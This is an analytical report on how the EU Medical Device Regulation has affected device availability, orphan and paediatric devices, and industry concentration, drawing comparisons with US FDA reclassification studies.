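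To measure the effect of the MDR, we would need to know how many devices were on sale before it, how many have since left the market, and how many would have left anyway. The EU lacks all three numbers, partly because its device database is still incomplete. Certificate counts are a poor substitute because a single certificate can cover one device or hundreds. Notified bodies had issued about 17,500 certificates under the MDR by October 2025, about 30% fewer than the 25,000 or so valid under the directives in April 2022, but many applications were still pending.

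Sales figures are also a poor measure of how many devices manufacturers have withdrawn. The European device market has grown by about 6% a year over the past decade, but thousands of devices could disappear with little effect on total revenue if they sold poorly.

If a manufacturer withdrew a device in the EU but kept selling it in the United States, that would be evidence that EU rules, rather than falling demand or an outdated design, led to the withdrawal. None of the surveys reported whether withdrawn devices were still on sale elsewhere, although one Austrian respondent mentioned leaving the EU to concentrate on the American market.

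The European Commission concluded that it could not yet credibly estimate how far the rules alone had affected the availability of devices. But it also wrote, in the same evaluation, that certain devices had become less available, particularly innovative and niche ones, and that compliance costs had led some manufacturers to withdraw from the market. Both statements can be true if the Commission meant that the rules reduced availability by an unknown amount. There is fairly good evidence that they reduced it, since manufacturers give the same explanation in different surveys and the cost of a certificate makes it plausible, but no comparable evidence of how much.

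### Notices of interrupted supply

Advance notices from manufacturers are another source of information that does not depend on surveys. Since 10 January 2025, manufacturers have had to give notice if they expect to interrupt or end the supply of certain devices, with custom-made devices exempt, according to the Slovenian regulator JAZMP's *SHORTAGE OF MEDICAL DEVICES*. The duty covers only cases that could cause serious harm, or a risk of it, to patients or public health, according to the Irish regulator HPRA's *Interruptions or discontinuations of medical device or IVD supply*.

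By late 2025, authorities had received about 40 notices, of which about a third, or roughly 13, concerned devices with no alternative. The market has hundreds of thousands of certified devices, and the European Commission described the number of notices as small. If the MDR were already removing essential products on a large scale, authorities would probably have received more notices.

The notices are an incomplete record. The duty to notify began after many of the withdrawals in the Austrian survey had probably taken place, and it doesn't cover devices whose disappearance would be merely inconvenient. Manufacturers must judge whether serious harm could follow, and the law firm Taylor Wessing thinks the vague wording leaves significant doubt about which situations are covered. Some of the 40 notices may also be unrelated to the MDR, because the duty applies to temporary interruptions and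 to diagnostic tests, whatever the cause.

Hospitals report more shortages than the notices suggest. Almost 60% of healthcare professionals had faced device shortages in the previous three years, according to evidence submitted to the Commission, and 61% of European hospital pharmacists reported shortages in their hospitals. But a device can be in short supply while it is still certified and in production. Nearly three-quarters of the manufacturers surveyed by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH had experienced supply chain problems in the previous five years, and they blamed raw materials, tariffs and transport as well as regulation.

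Authorities can also keep a device available without a certificate. Since 2020, EU countries have granted 750 exemptions from the usual MDR assessment because patients or public health needed a device. These exemptions cover fewer than 750 devices, since several countries often exempted the same one, and the period includes the pandemic. They may still have prevented some withdrawals that would have left patients without a substitute.

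## Devices for children and people with rare diseases

Manufacturers of devices for newborns and people with rare diseases have the fewest sales over which to spread the cost of a certificate. *Orphan Medical Devices and Pediatric Cardiology* (Melvin, Kenny and colleagues, 2022) reports that transposition of the great arteries, a heart defect in which the two main arteries are swapped, affects fewer than one baby in 3,000. The EU has roughly 3.6 million births a year, so fewer than 1,200 babies are born with the defect there each year, and they may need more than one size of each device.

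Evidence is scarce for the same reason. If a device causes no serious complications in n patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). To show that the rate is below 1%, a manufacturer therefore needs about 300 patients without a serious complication. The patients also differ a lot. The German paediatric cardiology society, DGPK, argues that the anatomy of heart defects varies too much for manufacturers to get a detailed approval for every situation.

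Doctors therefore often use devices off-label, for a purpose or a patient that the manufacturer's approval does not cover. According to Gewillig (2024), in *Disappearing Orphan Devices*, paediatric cardiologists do so in 63% of patients and in 99% of operations to implant a stent, a mesh tube that holds a vessel open. A manufacturer may not know that children depend on its product. For example, until 2021 Cook Medical sold a stent for kidney arteries in Europe that cardiologists also used to widen narrowed vessels in newborns. The company saw its withdrawal as a change to its range of kidney stents, but Cook's other stents of this type need thicker guidewires and may suit newborns less well.

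### How Europe came to rely on one maker of a heart catheter

In a baby with transposition, blood from the lungs flows straight back to the lungs, so the rest of the body gets too little oxygen. Doctors can thread a catheter into the heart, inflate a small balloon at its tip and pull it through the wall between the two upper chambers. This tears a hole that lets the blood mix, which can keep the baby alive until a surgeon corrects the defect. William Rashkind developed the procedure in 1966.

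In 2019 at least three companies sold these catheters in Europe: Edwards Lifesciences, Medtronic and NuMED. Edwards recalled its product that year, and Medtronic followed in 2020. Medtronic's catheters had failed in use and in quality tests, and in *Class 1 Device Recall Rashkind Balloon Septostomy Catheter* (2020) the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) attributed the fault to their design. The recall covered only 2,356 units, although Medtronic had distributed the model in the United States and about 50 other countries and territories.

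Both recalls came before the MDR applied, yet Gewillig lists the two catheters among the devices withdrawn during the transition to the new rules. The expected cost of a new certificate may have discouraged the companies from fixing the fault and selling the catheters again, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

That left NuMED, whose catheter, the Z-5, was in short supply worldwide by March 2022. In *Cathéters Z5* (2022), the French device regulator, ANSM, blamed the shortage on pandemic production problems and NuMED's monopoly. NuMED also had a newer model, the Z-6. NuMED told Melvin and colleagues that an EU assessment of its catheters would cost €135,844 every five years and take 18 to 24 months. Canada charged €7,412 plus a small annual fee and took 47 days. The US charged a one-time fee of €3,030, and the FDA cleared the Z-6 in 28 days, according to *K211910 Z-6 Atrioseptostomy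 Catheter* in the 510k Database.

The comparison exaggerates the difference somewhat. NuMED paid a discounted US fee for small businesses and used a short procedure for changes to an existing device, while the EU price was for a full assessment under new rules. The EU fee also looks smaller when spread over sales. Suppose European hospitals buy 600 of these catheters a year. A single supplier would have to add €45 to the price of each to recover the fee. If three companies each paid the fee and sold 200 a year, each would have to add €136. Hospitals would probably pay either amount for an emergency device, though the manufacturer would also have to recover its own spending on evidence. The fee is a bigger obstacle for a second supplier, which has to pay the full amount but shares the same few patients with the first.

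In December 2023 Gewillig said that the cost of the MDR had kept the Z-6 off the European market, and that hospitals were getting an FDA-approved balloon through six-month national exemptions. But in July 2023 doctors in Munich had called the Z-6 the only balloon available (Dalla Pozza, Hermann and Haas, *Balloon-Atrioseptostomy in Small Children Using an Embolectomy Catheter*, 2023). Both accounts could be true if German hospitals were getting the Z-6 under an exemption.

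The Munich doctors thought the Z-6 was awkward to use in babies under 2 kg. They instead treated a premature baby weighing 1.2 kg with a catheter designed to remove clots from arteries, and the baby's oxygen saturation rose from 65% to 85%. To make the hole wide enough, they had to inflate the catheter's balloon to twice the volume the manufacturer allows. The case shows that skilled doctors can sometimes improvise a substitute, but we can't tell from one success how often that would go wrong.

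NuMED had feared losing access to the EU market for at least a year from July 2023. Its Z-5 was still on sale in France in November 2025, so the extension of the transition in March 2023 probably helped it avoid this. The Z-6 was also on sale there by then, but ANSM reported in *Cathéters d’atrioseptostomie Z-6* (2025) that it had been in short supply since July. The distributor, pfm medical (2025), offered hospitals the Z-5 as a replacement. The recalls left Europe with one supplier, and the MDR probably made it harder for another to enter.

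### What clinicians reported

The BioMed Alliance, a group of 36 European medical and research societies, surveyed clinicians in August and September 2022 for *Clinicians concerned about limited availability of medical devices*. Of the 314 who replied, 53% had found that a device they normally used was no longer available. Asked about the affected device, 28% said they used it on children and 20% on people with rare diseases. About 71% could use an alternative, but only a third of those, or about 23% overall, considered it as effective.

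In almost a quarter of the answers about the cause, the company had given no reason or the clinician did not know it. Another 16% concerned CE marking and the MDR, 10% the capacity of notified bodies, and 18% the manufacturer's decision to discontinue the device. The BioMed Alliance concluded that most of the reasons were related to the MDR. This is true only if all the manufacturers' decisions count as MDR-related and the unknown reasons are excluded, which gives 57% (44 of 77 percentage points). If the manufacturers' decisions don't count as MDR-related, the share is 34%.

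The survey is useful for learning what happened in hospitals after a device became unavailable, since manufacturers rarely know whether the substitute worked. It is a poor measure of how often devices become unavailable because, like the manufacturers' surveys, it relied on people who chose to answer, and several of them may have reported the same device.

Gewillig's more specific list names 27 products or product lines that had been or were about to be withdrawn. They include stents, balloons and catheters for small children, but also a heating cushion and an older model of surgical robot. The list does not give a reason for each withdrawal. A count of withdrawals would also miss products abandoned during development. Two companies stopped developing stents that doctors could break open as a child grew, because the costs were too high for the expected market.

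Another of Gewillig's examples is a heart patch made from horse tissue. Surgeons had implanted more than 16,000 since 2012 without any safety recall or warning, but certification required 2,634 pages of documents and cost more than €811,000. Spread over five years at the average rate of about 1,450 patches a year, the cost is roughly €110 per patch.

The best summary of what is known is *Orphan and paediatric medical devices in Europe*, by Melvin, Dooms and colleagues (2024). They wrote that nobody knows how many devices for children and rare diseases exist in the EU or how many have been withdrawn, and that earlier surveys by clinical societies were not systematic. Their paper draws on professional experience and contains no new count. Gewillig also co-wrote both papers led by Melvin, so the three sources are less independent than they look. They are good evidence that particular devices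 became hard to get, but they don't show how many did or how often the MDR was the cause.

### Why the survey figures differ

EU guidance from 2024 defines an orphan device as one for a condition that affects no more than 12,000 people a year in the EU, where alternatives are insufficient or the device promises an added benefit. In the survey by BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH, 64% of manufacturers of orphan devices had discontinued at least one because of the EU rules. In the survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, only 7% of the manufacturers that had stopped supplying a product said that orphan or niche devices were among those affected. Most of the gap arises because the first figure is a share of orphan-device manufacturers, while the second is a share of all manufacturers that had stopped supplying a product.

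| Manufacturers that dropped an orphan device, as a share of | BVMed, MedicalMountains, SPECTARIS and VDGH | Austrian National Public Health Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Makers of orphan devices | 14 of 22 (64%) | Unknown |
| Manufacturers that had stopped supplying any product | Unknown | 5 of 73 (7%) |
| All manufacturers in the sample | 14 of 245 (6%) | 5 of 152 (3%) |

As shares of all manufacturers sampled, the two results are only three percentage points apart. Most manufacturers have no orphan devices to drop, so a low share of all manufacturers can still be a high share of the few that make them. If orphan device makers were as common in the Austrian sample as in the other one (9%), there would be about 14 of them, and five of 14 is 36%. That is still well below 64%, but with so few manufacturers, a few different answers would close the gap.

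The definitions differ too. The trade associations used the threshold of 12,000 people, while the Austrian category also included niche devices, which should have raised its count. The trade associations included diagnostic tests, which account for one of the 14 manufacturers, and asked only about products discontinued because of the rules. Even if their 22 manufacturers had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be from 43% to 80%.

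A third figure, from 2024, is that only 52% of manufacturers intended to transfer their orphan devices to the MDR. The other 48% had not necessarily decided to withdraw any devices, since some may have been undecided or waiting for lighter rules. None of the three figures gives the share of orphan devices that patients have lost, because all of them count companies.

### What the EU has done to keep these devices available

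The MDR had no special route for orphan devices when the EU adopted it. Under the 2024 guidance from a committee of national authorities and the Commission, notified bodies may certify an orphan device on limited evidence if the manufacturer collects more after the device goes on sale, for example through a patient registry. Manufacturers may also use data from the general population to help predict how a device will work in a small group.

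The guidance's definition covers only devices "specifically intended" for the rare condition, so a kidney stent that doctors use in newborns would not qualify unless its manufacturer sought approval for that use. Data from off-label use count only for legacy devices in exceptional cases. The guidance is therefore least helpful for devices used off-label, even though paediatric cardiologists use these more than any others.

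Melvin and colleagues say notified bodies may also hesitate to accept limited evidence because the authority that supervises them might object at the next audit. *Orphan medical devices*, a comparison of EU and US policy published in January 2026, calls for a binding legal definition of orphan devices. A definition might reassure notified bodies, but it would not reduce their fees. Melvin and colleagues suggest that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) or a national authority could instead assess orphan devices at low cost.

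The EMA already runs a pilot programme in which manufacturers can consult expert panels on their clinical strategy and notified bodies can ask for advice during an assessment. A notified body cannot tell a manufacturer how to develop its device, as Vogl (2024) of the EMA noted in *Expert panels orphan device pilot*, so a company may spend years on a study and then learn that it needed a different one. Good advice can prevent this, but the manufacturer must still pay for the right study. Devices for children and for life-threatening conditions are among those given priority, according to the EMA's *Medical devices*. The Commission also plans a dedicated panel for orphan and paediatric devices, as reported in Citeline's *Plans For Specific EU Orphan And Pediatric Device Expert Panel*.

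The national exemptions from MDR assessment are called derogations. The authority that grants a derogation assesses the device in place of a notified body. In France, ANSM (2025) still asks for laboratory and clinical data and may refuse the request. Sometimes the hospital has to apply for each patient. A derogation applies in one country. The Commission can extend it to the whole EU, but by October 2022 it had never done so.

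This makes the total of about 750 derogations hard to interpret. If all 27 EU countries exempted the same heart catheter for six months at a time, they would issue 54 derogations a year for that one product, so 750 would keep about 14 products available for a year. Derogations are reasonable for a temporary shortage, but a manufacturer can hardly plan production around permissions that expire every six months.

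### The American exemption

The United States has had a separate route since 1990, the humanitarian device exemption. According to RAPS, it covers devices that treat or diagnose conditions affecting no more than 8,000 people a year in the country, and there must be no comparable device on the market. The manufacturer must show that the device is reasonably safe and that its probable benefit outweighs the risk, but does not have to prove effectiveness as makers of other high-risk devices do. In return, the law restricts profits on many of these devices, although makers of paediatric devices can be exempt.

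The American and European thresholds cover similarly rare conditions, at about one person in 42,000 a year and one in 37,000 respectively. The main difference is that the American exemption is part of the law and changes what the manufacturer must prove, whereas the EU guidance advises notified bodies on how to apply an unchanged requirement. The United States also let existing devices stay on sale when it introduced device regulation in 1976, but the MDR requires makers of old devices to recertify them.

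However, the Z-6 reached American hospitals so quickly through the FDA's ordinary procedure for devices similar to one already on sale, not through the exemption. The exemption also hasn't made small markets profitable. In a 2018 FDA survey, clinicians named development costs and lack of profit as the two largest obstacles to new devices for rare diseases. A lighter standard of proof can keep some products on sale that would otherwise disappear, but it leaves more uncertainty about whether they work.

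### Social value and sales

A uniform evidence requirement tends to remove low-volume products first, whatever their social value, because manufacturers weigh the cost of certification against revenue. Higher prices could keep some of these products on the market, but a hospital with a fixed budget may be unable to pay more, even if it might gladly do so to save a newborn. The manufacturer of a kidney stent also cannot charge for a benefit to newborns that it does not know about. The products most at risk are therefore those whose sales do not reflect their high value to patients.

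## Whether the EU rules have consolidated the device industry

About half of the manufacturers in the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey had dropped a product, but all of them were still in business. To judge whether the MDR has consolidated the industry, we should count only closures, takeovers and gains in market share by the leading manufacturers. A manufacturer that drops a product or stops selling in the EU can also lead to consolidation, if its customers turn to a company that was already large.

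These events change concentration by different amounts. If four companies each sell 25% of one type of implant, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 2,500.

| Event | New market shares (%) | Index |
|---|---|---|
| A company from outside this market buys one of the four | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 2,500 |
| All four stay, but one wins customers from the others | 40, 20, 20, 20 | 2,800 |
| One closes or leaves the EU, and the others split its customers evenly | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 3,333 |
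| One of the four buys another | 50, 25, 25 | 3,750 |

A count of takeovers therefore means little unless we know who bought whom, and concentration can rise without a single closure.

### What companies told EY

The consultancy EY studied the effects of the MDR and its sister law on diagnostic tests for the European Commission in 2023 and 2024. It conducted 41 interviews and an online survey of 470 respondents, including consultants and notified bodies. According to RAPS's *EU-commissioned study finds MDR, IVDR have dampened medical device investment* (2026), 57% of respondents said they had reduced their range of devices.

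RAPS gives two figures for companies that went further. Its summary says 17% had stopped producing devices entirely, but the sentence it quotes from the study says 24% had "ceased production of devices for the EU market". The figures may come from different questions. The quoted one is safer to use, though it could mean that a company stopped making one device for the EU or that it left the EU altogether. The first meaning is more likely, because if 24% of Europe's roughly 38,000 medical technology companies had stopped serving the EU, hospitals would surely have noticed the loss of more than 9,000 suppliers. Even a company that left the EU may still be in business elsewhere.

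Large companies were also more likely to have cut their range (69%) than small and medium-sized ones (13%). The overall figure of 57% implies that about 79% of the companies that answered were large, but only about 10% of companies in the industry are. If the 69% and 13% rates held across the whole industry, about 19% of companies would have cut their range.

EY's figures are not evidence that the MDR led large manufacturers to drop a bigger share of their products, because a company with more products has more chances to drop one. If manufacturers dropped 5% of all products at random, a company with three products would have a 14% chance of dropping at least one, and a company with 23 products would have a 69% chance. The survey may also have missed the worst losses among small companies. A company whose only product becomes unprofitable leaves the market or closes, and is then unlikely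 to fill in a questionnaire.

If large manufacturers really are dropping more of their minor products, small specialists could pick up the customers. NuMED, a company small enough to qualify for reduced fees in the United States, became Europe's only supplier of heart catheters for newborns after two large companies recalled theirs. That market became a monopoly even though the large companies had left it. The MDR did not cause those recalls, but something similar could happen if large companies abandon a product because of the cost of a certificate.

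### Whether small manufacturers have disappeared

There is good evidence that small manufacturers are under pressure. The European Commission found that notified bodies and EU countries apply the rules differently, which affects costs and delays, and that this hurts small and medium-sized companies most. Companies and other interested parties also told the Commission that manufacturers increasingly launch new devices first in other regions, particularly the United States, where small companies see approval as faster, cheaper and more predictable.

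The best figures on this shift come from a 2024 survey by the trade association MedTech Europe. The number of device makers choosing the EU for their first launch had fallen by 33% among large companies and 19% among small and medium-sized ones, according to Citeline's *Study: How Cost And Timeline Uncertainty Plague Medtech In The EU*. Large companies again reported the stronger reaction, perhaps because they already have sales offices and regulatory staff in other countries. But a company that launches in the United States first may still sell in Europe a year or two later, so these figures are evidence of delay, not closures.

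Many small manufacturers have also obtained certification. MedTech Europe (2025) reported that 93% of the 138 device makers in the same survey had moved at least part of their range to the MDR. Large companies made up about half of the sample, so even if every company that had moved nothing was small or medium-sized, more than four-fifths of the small and medium-sized companies had moved something. The Austrian survey included 86 manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees. Only 29 manufacturers of any size lacked signed agreements with notified bodies for all their devices, so at least 57 of the 86 had such agreements, although an agreement is only the start of an assessment.

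Neither survey could count companies that had already closed. Business registers and insolvency records could show those closures, but small companies also close in normal times. If 4% closed every year, about 18% would be gone after five years even without a change in the rules. A convincing study would compare closure rates before and after the MDR for makers of devices that need a notified body and makers of simple devices that do not.

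Takeovers are even harder to interpret. Many medical start-ups plan from the beginning to sell themselves to a large manufacturer, so a sale may be a sign of success. The MDR could increase takeovers, because a start-up that cannot afford to certify its product has more reason to sell, or reduce them, because a buyer has less reason to pay for a product that may need two more years of paperwork. Interest rates and the pandemic could also have contributed to any rise in takeovers after 2021.

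### Why a growing market can still concentrate

Defenders of the MDR can point out that the European device market has grown by about 6% a year over the past decade. The Commission also found that medical device patents granted rose by 29.5% between 2017 and 2024, and patent applications by 19%. An industry in serious trouble would probably not show this growth.

But they do not show which companies are growing. Suppose the leading companies have 40% of a market that grows by 6% a year for ten years, while their own sales grow by 8% a year. Everyone else's sales still grow by about 4.4% a year, so few companies would feel squeezed out, but the leaders' share rises to 48%.

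A loss of competition can also make a market grow, by raising prices. The 6% measures sales at manufacturers' prices, so if the last remaining supplier of a device raises its price by 10% and sells the same number, the market for that device grows by 10%. The Commission attributes the expansion mostly to broader market growth and rising demand, and cautions that it does not necessarily mean a proportional increase in innovation or competitiveness. Manufacturers also did not have to comply with the MDR for about the first half of the decade.

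Patents measure invention, and their owners may be large companies or may launch the resulting device outside Europe. Patent offices also take years to grant patents, so some granted by 2024 cover inventions that predate the new rules. The Commission wrote that the continued capacity for innovation was not yet apparent in products on the market.

MedTech Europe's survey gives a rough idea of how unequal the industry is. The 138 device makers that responded were fewer than one in 200 of Europe's medical technology companies, but they had about 35–40% of the revenue in the device market. Yet if 70 large companies shared that revenue equally, they would add only about 20 points to a concentration index for the whole industry. The index could therefore be low even if there were monopolies in particular devices. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it cannot show whether inequality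 has risen.

### What the EU device database could settle

None of these surveys compared market shares before and after the MDR, and the Commission acknowledged that data on competition under the old directives were limited. The database at the time held only some information on class I devices, the simplest ones, and neither doctors nor the public could see it. The argument that the MDR consolidated the industry therefore relies on a plausible mechanism. The argument against relies on growth and patent figures, which would look much the same whether or not the industry had consolidated.

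The new European database, EUDAMED, could make consolidation easier to measure. Under the Commission's timetable, its sections on companies, devices, certificates and market surveillance became mandatory on 28 May 2026. Researchers could use the database with the EU's standard classification of device types to count the independent manufacturers of each type now, and repeat the count after the 2027 and 2028 deadlines for legacy devices. If the number of companies making a certain catheter fell from six to two, while the number making comparable class I products stayed the same, the MDR would be the likely cause.

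Researchers would also have to add ownership records, because several manufacturers in the database may belong to one group and should not be counted as rivals. They would need sales figures too, perhaps from hospital purchasing records, because one of six suppliers can hold 90% of the market. Device tracking codes do not yet apply to legacy devices, so early counts might miss some manufacturers. Counts that start in 2026 also cannot include the companies that left between 2017 and 2025.

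### Reduced fees for small manufacturers

The EU has proposed relief for small manufacturers, which could show whether strict certification has to burden them most. On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed lower notified-body fees for these manufacturers, an end to the fixed five-year life of certificates, and special routes for orphan devices and for breakthrough devices, meaning highly innovative ones that promise a large benefit. Doctors had asked for similar changes in July 2025, when the BioMed Alliance (2025) recommended reducing assessment costs for orphan and paediatric devices, some legacy devices and some applications from small and medium-sized companies.

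A discount can only reduce the part of the cost that goes to the notified body. Suppose small companies paid half the usual fees. At the Austrian averages, a product certificate costs €426,105 over five years, and about half of that goes to the notified body, so the discount would save about a quarter. With a margin of €1,000 per unit, the manufacturer would need to sell about 64 units a year to cover the cost, instead of 85. But in the Commission's cost figures, notified body fees are only 12% of the initial cost of a first product certificate, so halving them would save 6%.

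Small companies may also lack the expertise to prepare a good application. In the Commission's evaluation, 71% of notified bodies said more than half of the clinical evaluation reports they received were incomplete or inaccurate. Early discussions with the notified body might help, but about three-quarters of the bodies that offered them estimated that the discussions shortened the assessment by less than 25%, or not at all.

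Someone also has to pay for the discount. If a notified body assesses 100 products a year at €80,000 each, 40 of them for small companies, halving the fee for those 40 would cost it €1.6 million. To recover the money, it would have to charge about €27,000 more for each of the other 60 products, an increase of a third. This would shift the burden to larger companies, as intended. But the notified body might instead serve its full-price customers first, and small companies would then lose some of their savings to delays. It could also raise its list prices before applying the discount. Regulators would find this hard to spot, because most notified bodies do not follow the EU's standard template for publishing fees.

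A discount based on company size doesn't help keep a large company's rarely used products on the market. A multinational that sells 20 units of a catheter a year would still pay the full fee. If notified bodies raised fees for large customers to fund the discount, it would pay more than it does now and have another reason to drop the catheter. The discount could therefore slow consolidation but speed up withdrawals. A separate route for orphan devices avoids this problem because eligibility depends on the product. The Commission has proposed both the discount and the separate route.

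### The dispute over renewing certificates

Ending the five-year limit would lower costs for companies of every size. Germany, France and Denmark supported abolishing renewal and estimated that this would save about €227 million a year, according to *MDR-Reform*, a statement by the German industry association Pharma Deutschland. That is about 0.13% of the €170 billion European device market, or about €6,000 for each of the 38,000 companies if they shared it equally. The actual savings would be uneven, because many companies have no certificates and a large manufacturer may have hundreds. Most of the money could therefore go to large companies, even if the saving mattered more to a small one with a product that barely covers its costs.

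On 8 December 2026 EU health ministers adopted a common negotiating position on the reform, as SigmaLive's *Συμβούλιο Υγείας ΕΕ* (2026) reported. They did not support abolishing certificate renewal completely, so manufacturers of high-risk devices would still have to renew. Pharma Deutschland criticised this as a missed opportunity to cut bureaucracy.

TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, thinks the ministers would relax the rules too much. In *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed parts of their position but warned that fewer independent checks would leave gaps in safety. It also objected to weaker safety requirements for AI in medical devices. The Commission's proposal would amend the list of product laws in the EU's AI Act. Notified bodies elsewhere have also raised safety concerns about the reform and suggested changes to the Commission's plan to adapt surveillance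 to the risk of each device.

These organisations have a financial interest in the outcome, because notified bodies earn money from every assessment. They also know better than most what an assessment finds. The disagreement is largely about how many dangerous devices a renewal would catch that regular audits and incident reports would miss. Notified bodies rarely refuse an application on safety grounds, which suggests that renewals would catch few. But manufacturers may take more care with their records and patient follow-up because they expect a full review, and a count of refusals would not show that benefit.

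TÜV-Verband would prefer to give lighter and cheaper checks to manufacturers that have proven their quality and safety. That could direct inspectors towards the companies most likely to cause harm. However, it would probably favour established manufacturers, because a start-up has no record and would pay the full price in the years when it could least afford to. If the aim is to keep small companies in the market, a discount based on size would work better, even though careless small companies would also get it.

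The reform is not yet law. In June 2026 national delegations supported its aims but thought the text needed more work, according to EPR's *Cyprus Presidency of the Council of the EU Presents Progress Report* (2026). The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, RAPS reported. The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text, so nobody knows yet whether the discounts work. As the deadlines for legacy devices approach, many small manufacturers may have to decide whether to pay for a certificate before they know what it will cost.

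## What approval rules and privacy law did to competition elsewhere

The MDR applied to nearly every medical device in the EU at once, so researchers have no similar devices under the old rules to compare with. Until 2026, according to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the MDR's delays reduce innovation rested largely on companies' self-reports. Other rules allow better comparisons. For example, the FDA, the American regulator, has eased its requirements for some types of device but not others. If costly approval keeps companies out, more should have entered where the FDA eased its requirements.

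### American devices moved to lighter regulation

American law sorts devices into three classes, which do not match the EU's exactly. Makers of most Class I devices only have to register their factory. For Class II, a manufacturer usually has to show that its device is equivalent to one already on sale. In a 2010 survey of 204 mostly young companies, this cost $24 million on average and delayed the launch by ten months. Class III generally requires clinical evidence, at an average cost of $75 million. Clinical studies make up the largest part of that cost, and the European certificate costs given earlier exclude them.

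The FDA can move a type of device to a lower class as experience with it accumulates. In *Regulating the Innovators* (2025), the economist Parker Rogers studied what happened after such moves. The paper covers 12 types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, including daily-wear soft contact lenses, and dozens of simpler types, such as ventilator tubing, that went from Class II to Class I, mainly in 1996 and 1998.

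To separate the effect of each move from other changes, such as growing demand, Rogers used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group. The FDA moved daily-wear lenses to Class II but kept extended-wear lenses in Class III. Suppose patents for daily-wear lenses rose from 8 to 22 a year while those for extended-wear lenses rose from 8 to 10. The estimated effect of the move would be 14 − 2 = 12 patents a year.

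Device types changed class in different years, which can distort the comparison. A type that changed class in 1999 may still be attracting companies in 2005, so it is a poor comparison for a type that changes in 2005. A "stacked" design builds a separate small dataset for each change, containing the type that changed and suitable types that did not, and then estimates one average effect across all the datasets.

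The method works only if both groups would otherwise have developed alike. Rogers tried three comparison groups: device types with similar figures before the move, types that treat similar conditions, and types that the FDA moved later. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand. The timing of the moves also seems to have had little to do with new technology. For example, the FDA took about ten years to move contact lenses, partly because the evidence it needed was in companies' confidential files. But the FDA chose types with relatively good safety records, so the results may not hold for riskier devices.

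### Which companies entered

The table gives yearly averages per device type before each move, and the change estimated using Rogers's preferred comparison. Companies do not need clearance for most Class I devices, so FDA applications cannot show who entered after the second kind of move.

| | Before (Class III) | Change after move to Class II | Before (Class II) | Change after move to Class I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
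| Patents filed | 8.25 | +11.62 (141%) | 16.46 | +10.35 (63%, not significant) |
| Newcomers applying to the FDA | 0.07 | +0.42 (600%) | No data | No data |
| Established companies applying for this type for the first time | 0.28 | +1.38 (493%) | No data | No data |
| Newcomers filing patents | 3.87 | +6.36 (164%) | 7.45 | +5.38 (72%) |
| Established companies filing patents for this type for the first time | 1.55 | +0.57 (not significant) | 2.32 | +0.32 (not significant) |

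The 600% rise starts from a low base. Before the move, a typical Class III device type attracted one new entrant every 14 years, and afterwards one every two years. Established companies account for about three-quarters of the additional entrants in the FDA's records, but nearly all of those in the patent records were newcomers, perhaps because many small inventors never bring a device to market themselves. Expensive approval had therefore been keeping out large companies as well as small ones.

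Companies with the least FDA experience, which Rogers measured by the total days a company had spent waiting for FDA decisions, gained the most. After the move to Class II, the least experienced quarter of companies submitted about 850% more new devices, and the most experienced quarter about 50% more. These percentages exaggerate the gap because inexperienced companies had submitted few devices before, but they suggest that knowing how to deal with a regulator is an advantage. Company size and FDA experience were unrelated in the data, so a large company entering the industry may lack this advantage too.

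The companies with the fewest assets also increased their patenting the most. Rogers had asset figures only for publicly traded companies, so the smallest companies in this comparison were not ten-person start-ups. There is some evidence that start-ups entered as well. Rogers checked 20 new makers of spinal implants that applied after the FDA eased the rules in 2008. Only one was a subsidiary, and larger companies bought only two of the 20 over the next 13 years.

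The size of these effects depends on how Rogers calculated them. In a draft from two years earlier, Rogers (2023) estimated a tenfold increase in newcomers after moves to Class II, and a 200% increase after moves to Class I, compared with 72% in the later version. Rogers found in both versions that lighter rules brought in more companies, and that conclusion is safer than any of the percentages.

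### Prices and safety after the rules became lighter

Payments for outpatient procedures that use the devices fell after moves to Class I. Rogers reports a fall of 32%, but the estimate is −0.32 on a logarithmic scale, which is a fall of about 27%. The fall was about 13% when human coders, instead of a language model, matched devices to procedures. Moves to Class II had no clear effect on prices, though Rogers could match only three of the 12 device types to procedures.

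The safety results are less reassuring than the paper's summary, in which Rogers states that severe adverse events did not increase. After device types moved to Class II, reported hospitalisations rose by about three a year per type in Rogers's preferred comparison, from a starting level of one every four years. The other two comparisons gave increases of similar size, but these could be due to chance. More patients were probably using the devices by then, and Rogers had too few procedure records to work out the risk per use, so it is unclear whether the devices became more dangerous or were just used more.

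Rogers estimates that hospitalisations after moves to Class I were 61–71% lower than they would otherwise have been. The preferred estimate is a reduction of 1.77 a year, but the starting level was only 0.14, so hospitalisations can't have fallen by that much from where they started. Reported injuries must have risen in the comparison types and risen less, if at all, in the types with lighter rules.

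Rogers attributes the improvement in safety to liability. In the 1990s, FDA clearance protected many Class II manufacturers from lawsuits, and a move to Class I removed that protection. Large companies improved safety more than small ones, which had fewer assets to lose in court.

A later change helps separate the effect of lawsuits from the effect of approval. In 2015 the FDA dropped the clearance requirement for more than 200 types of Class II device. This left the manufacturers as liable as before, because court rulings had already removed most of their legal protection. Injuries, deaths and recalls did not change measurably. The number of newcomers filing patents nearly doubled within two years. In the first two years after the 1990s moves, it had risen by only 14%, which could be due to chance. Entry therefore seems to have grown faster when lighter rules did not also expose companies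 to more lawsuits.

Safety also depended on how long a type of device had existed. Rogers estimated that moving a device from Class III to Class II stopped making the mix of reported events more serious once the type was about 30 years old. For moves from Class II to Class I, the figure was 63 years. These rough thresholds fit the explanation that engineers and doctors learn little from more testing when they already know how a product fails. The same reasoning would favour strict testing of products whose failures nobody yet understands.

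### Why the first company waits longest

A company that invents a new type of device also faces the risk that the FDA has not decided how to assess it. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern found that pioneers spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed them, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. The delay is 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to the Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*.

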